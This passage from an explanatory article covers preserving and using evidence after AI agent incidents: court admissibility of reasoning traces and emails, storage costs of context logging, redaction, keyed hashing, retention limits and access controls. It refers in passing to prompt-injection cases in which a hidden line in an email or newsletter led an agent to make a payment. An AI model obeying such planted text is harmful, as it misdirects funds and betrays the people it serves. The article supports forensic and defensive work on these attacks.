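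The hearsay rule restricts the use of people's out-of-court statements to prove that what those statements assert is true. Federal courts have generally treated purely machine-generated records as outside the rule. The attacker's email is usually admissible because an investigator offers it to show what the model received, not to prove that its contents are true. An agent's reasoning trace is a harder case because a party may want to use it to prove why the agent acted. No person wrote the trace, so the dispute would probably be about its reliability.

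Expert testimony that a hidden line caused a payment must meet Rule 702. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges may consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs and whether other experts accept it. A court can assess a replay with a stated range. AgentLoupe would be harder to defend because its developers have not measured how often it creates false links.

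The federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. The rule, which is not yet in force, would apply Rule 702's reliability standards to some machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. Sardianos and colleagues note that admissibility in cases covered by the EU rules depends on each country's procedural law.

They also note that defendants often cannot inspect the proprietary systems that produced evidence against them. HANSARD would partly address this by having each company continuously publish fingerprints of its logs and disclose the contents only under legal process. A court could then check that a disclosed log matches its published fingerprint without making the company publish its model.

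### The cost of keeping more

Full recording can take a lot of storage because agents resend their history with each model call. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 after each call. Saving the complete context for 40 calls would take 1.96 million tokens. Saving each passage once would take 88,000, plus a short list for each call showing which passages it included and in what order. The investigator could still rebuild every context exactly using less than a twentieth of the storage.

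Recording every prompt creates a privacy problem, because the context window may include customers' messages, medical details or passwords. The archive would also be an attractive target for attackers. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

Redaction reduces the risk but can remove evidence. If software blanks out every account number, an investigator can't tell whether the agent paid the account on the bill. Replacing each number with its own code, used everywhere that number appears, would preserve that comparison. A replay would still differ from the original, because the model would receive the code instead of the number.

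A hash can also replace sensitive text, though a plain hash protects short values poorly. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possibilities, and an ordinary computer can quickly hash them all and look for a match. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret key, prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping hashes for years and the content for less time. This works well if someone else still has the content. For example, an investigator could check a supplier's copy of an old newsletter against the hash. If no copy survives, the investigator can't recover the planted line from the hash.

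Short retention limits the damage from a leak, but many incidents go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic discovered the false Philadelphia tip after 72 days, when a 30-day limit would already have removed the transcript. It didn't find the January break-in until August, so even the AI Act's six-month minimum might have been too short. One compromise is to delete routine content after a fixed period but keep any session connected to an alert or complaint. That would not have saved either of these transcripts, because nobody had linked a complaint to them in time.

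An organisation that restricts access can keep more records without exposing them to everyone who maintains the software. It can store prompts separately from routine logs, encrypt them, require two people to approve access and record each time someone opens them. The people responsible for the agent should not be able to delete these records on their own.

Some customers have contracts under which the model provider keeps no prompts or responses. This protects confidential text from a leak or a legal demand at the provider, but the provider then can't supply a missing context window after an attack. A customer that runs the agent on its own machines can usually keep a record. With a hosted agent, the provider would have to send the record to storage that the customer controls before deleting its own copy.
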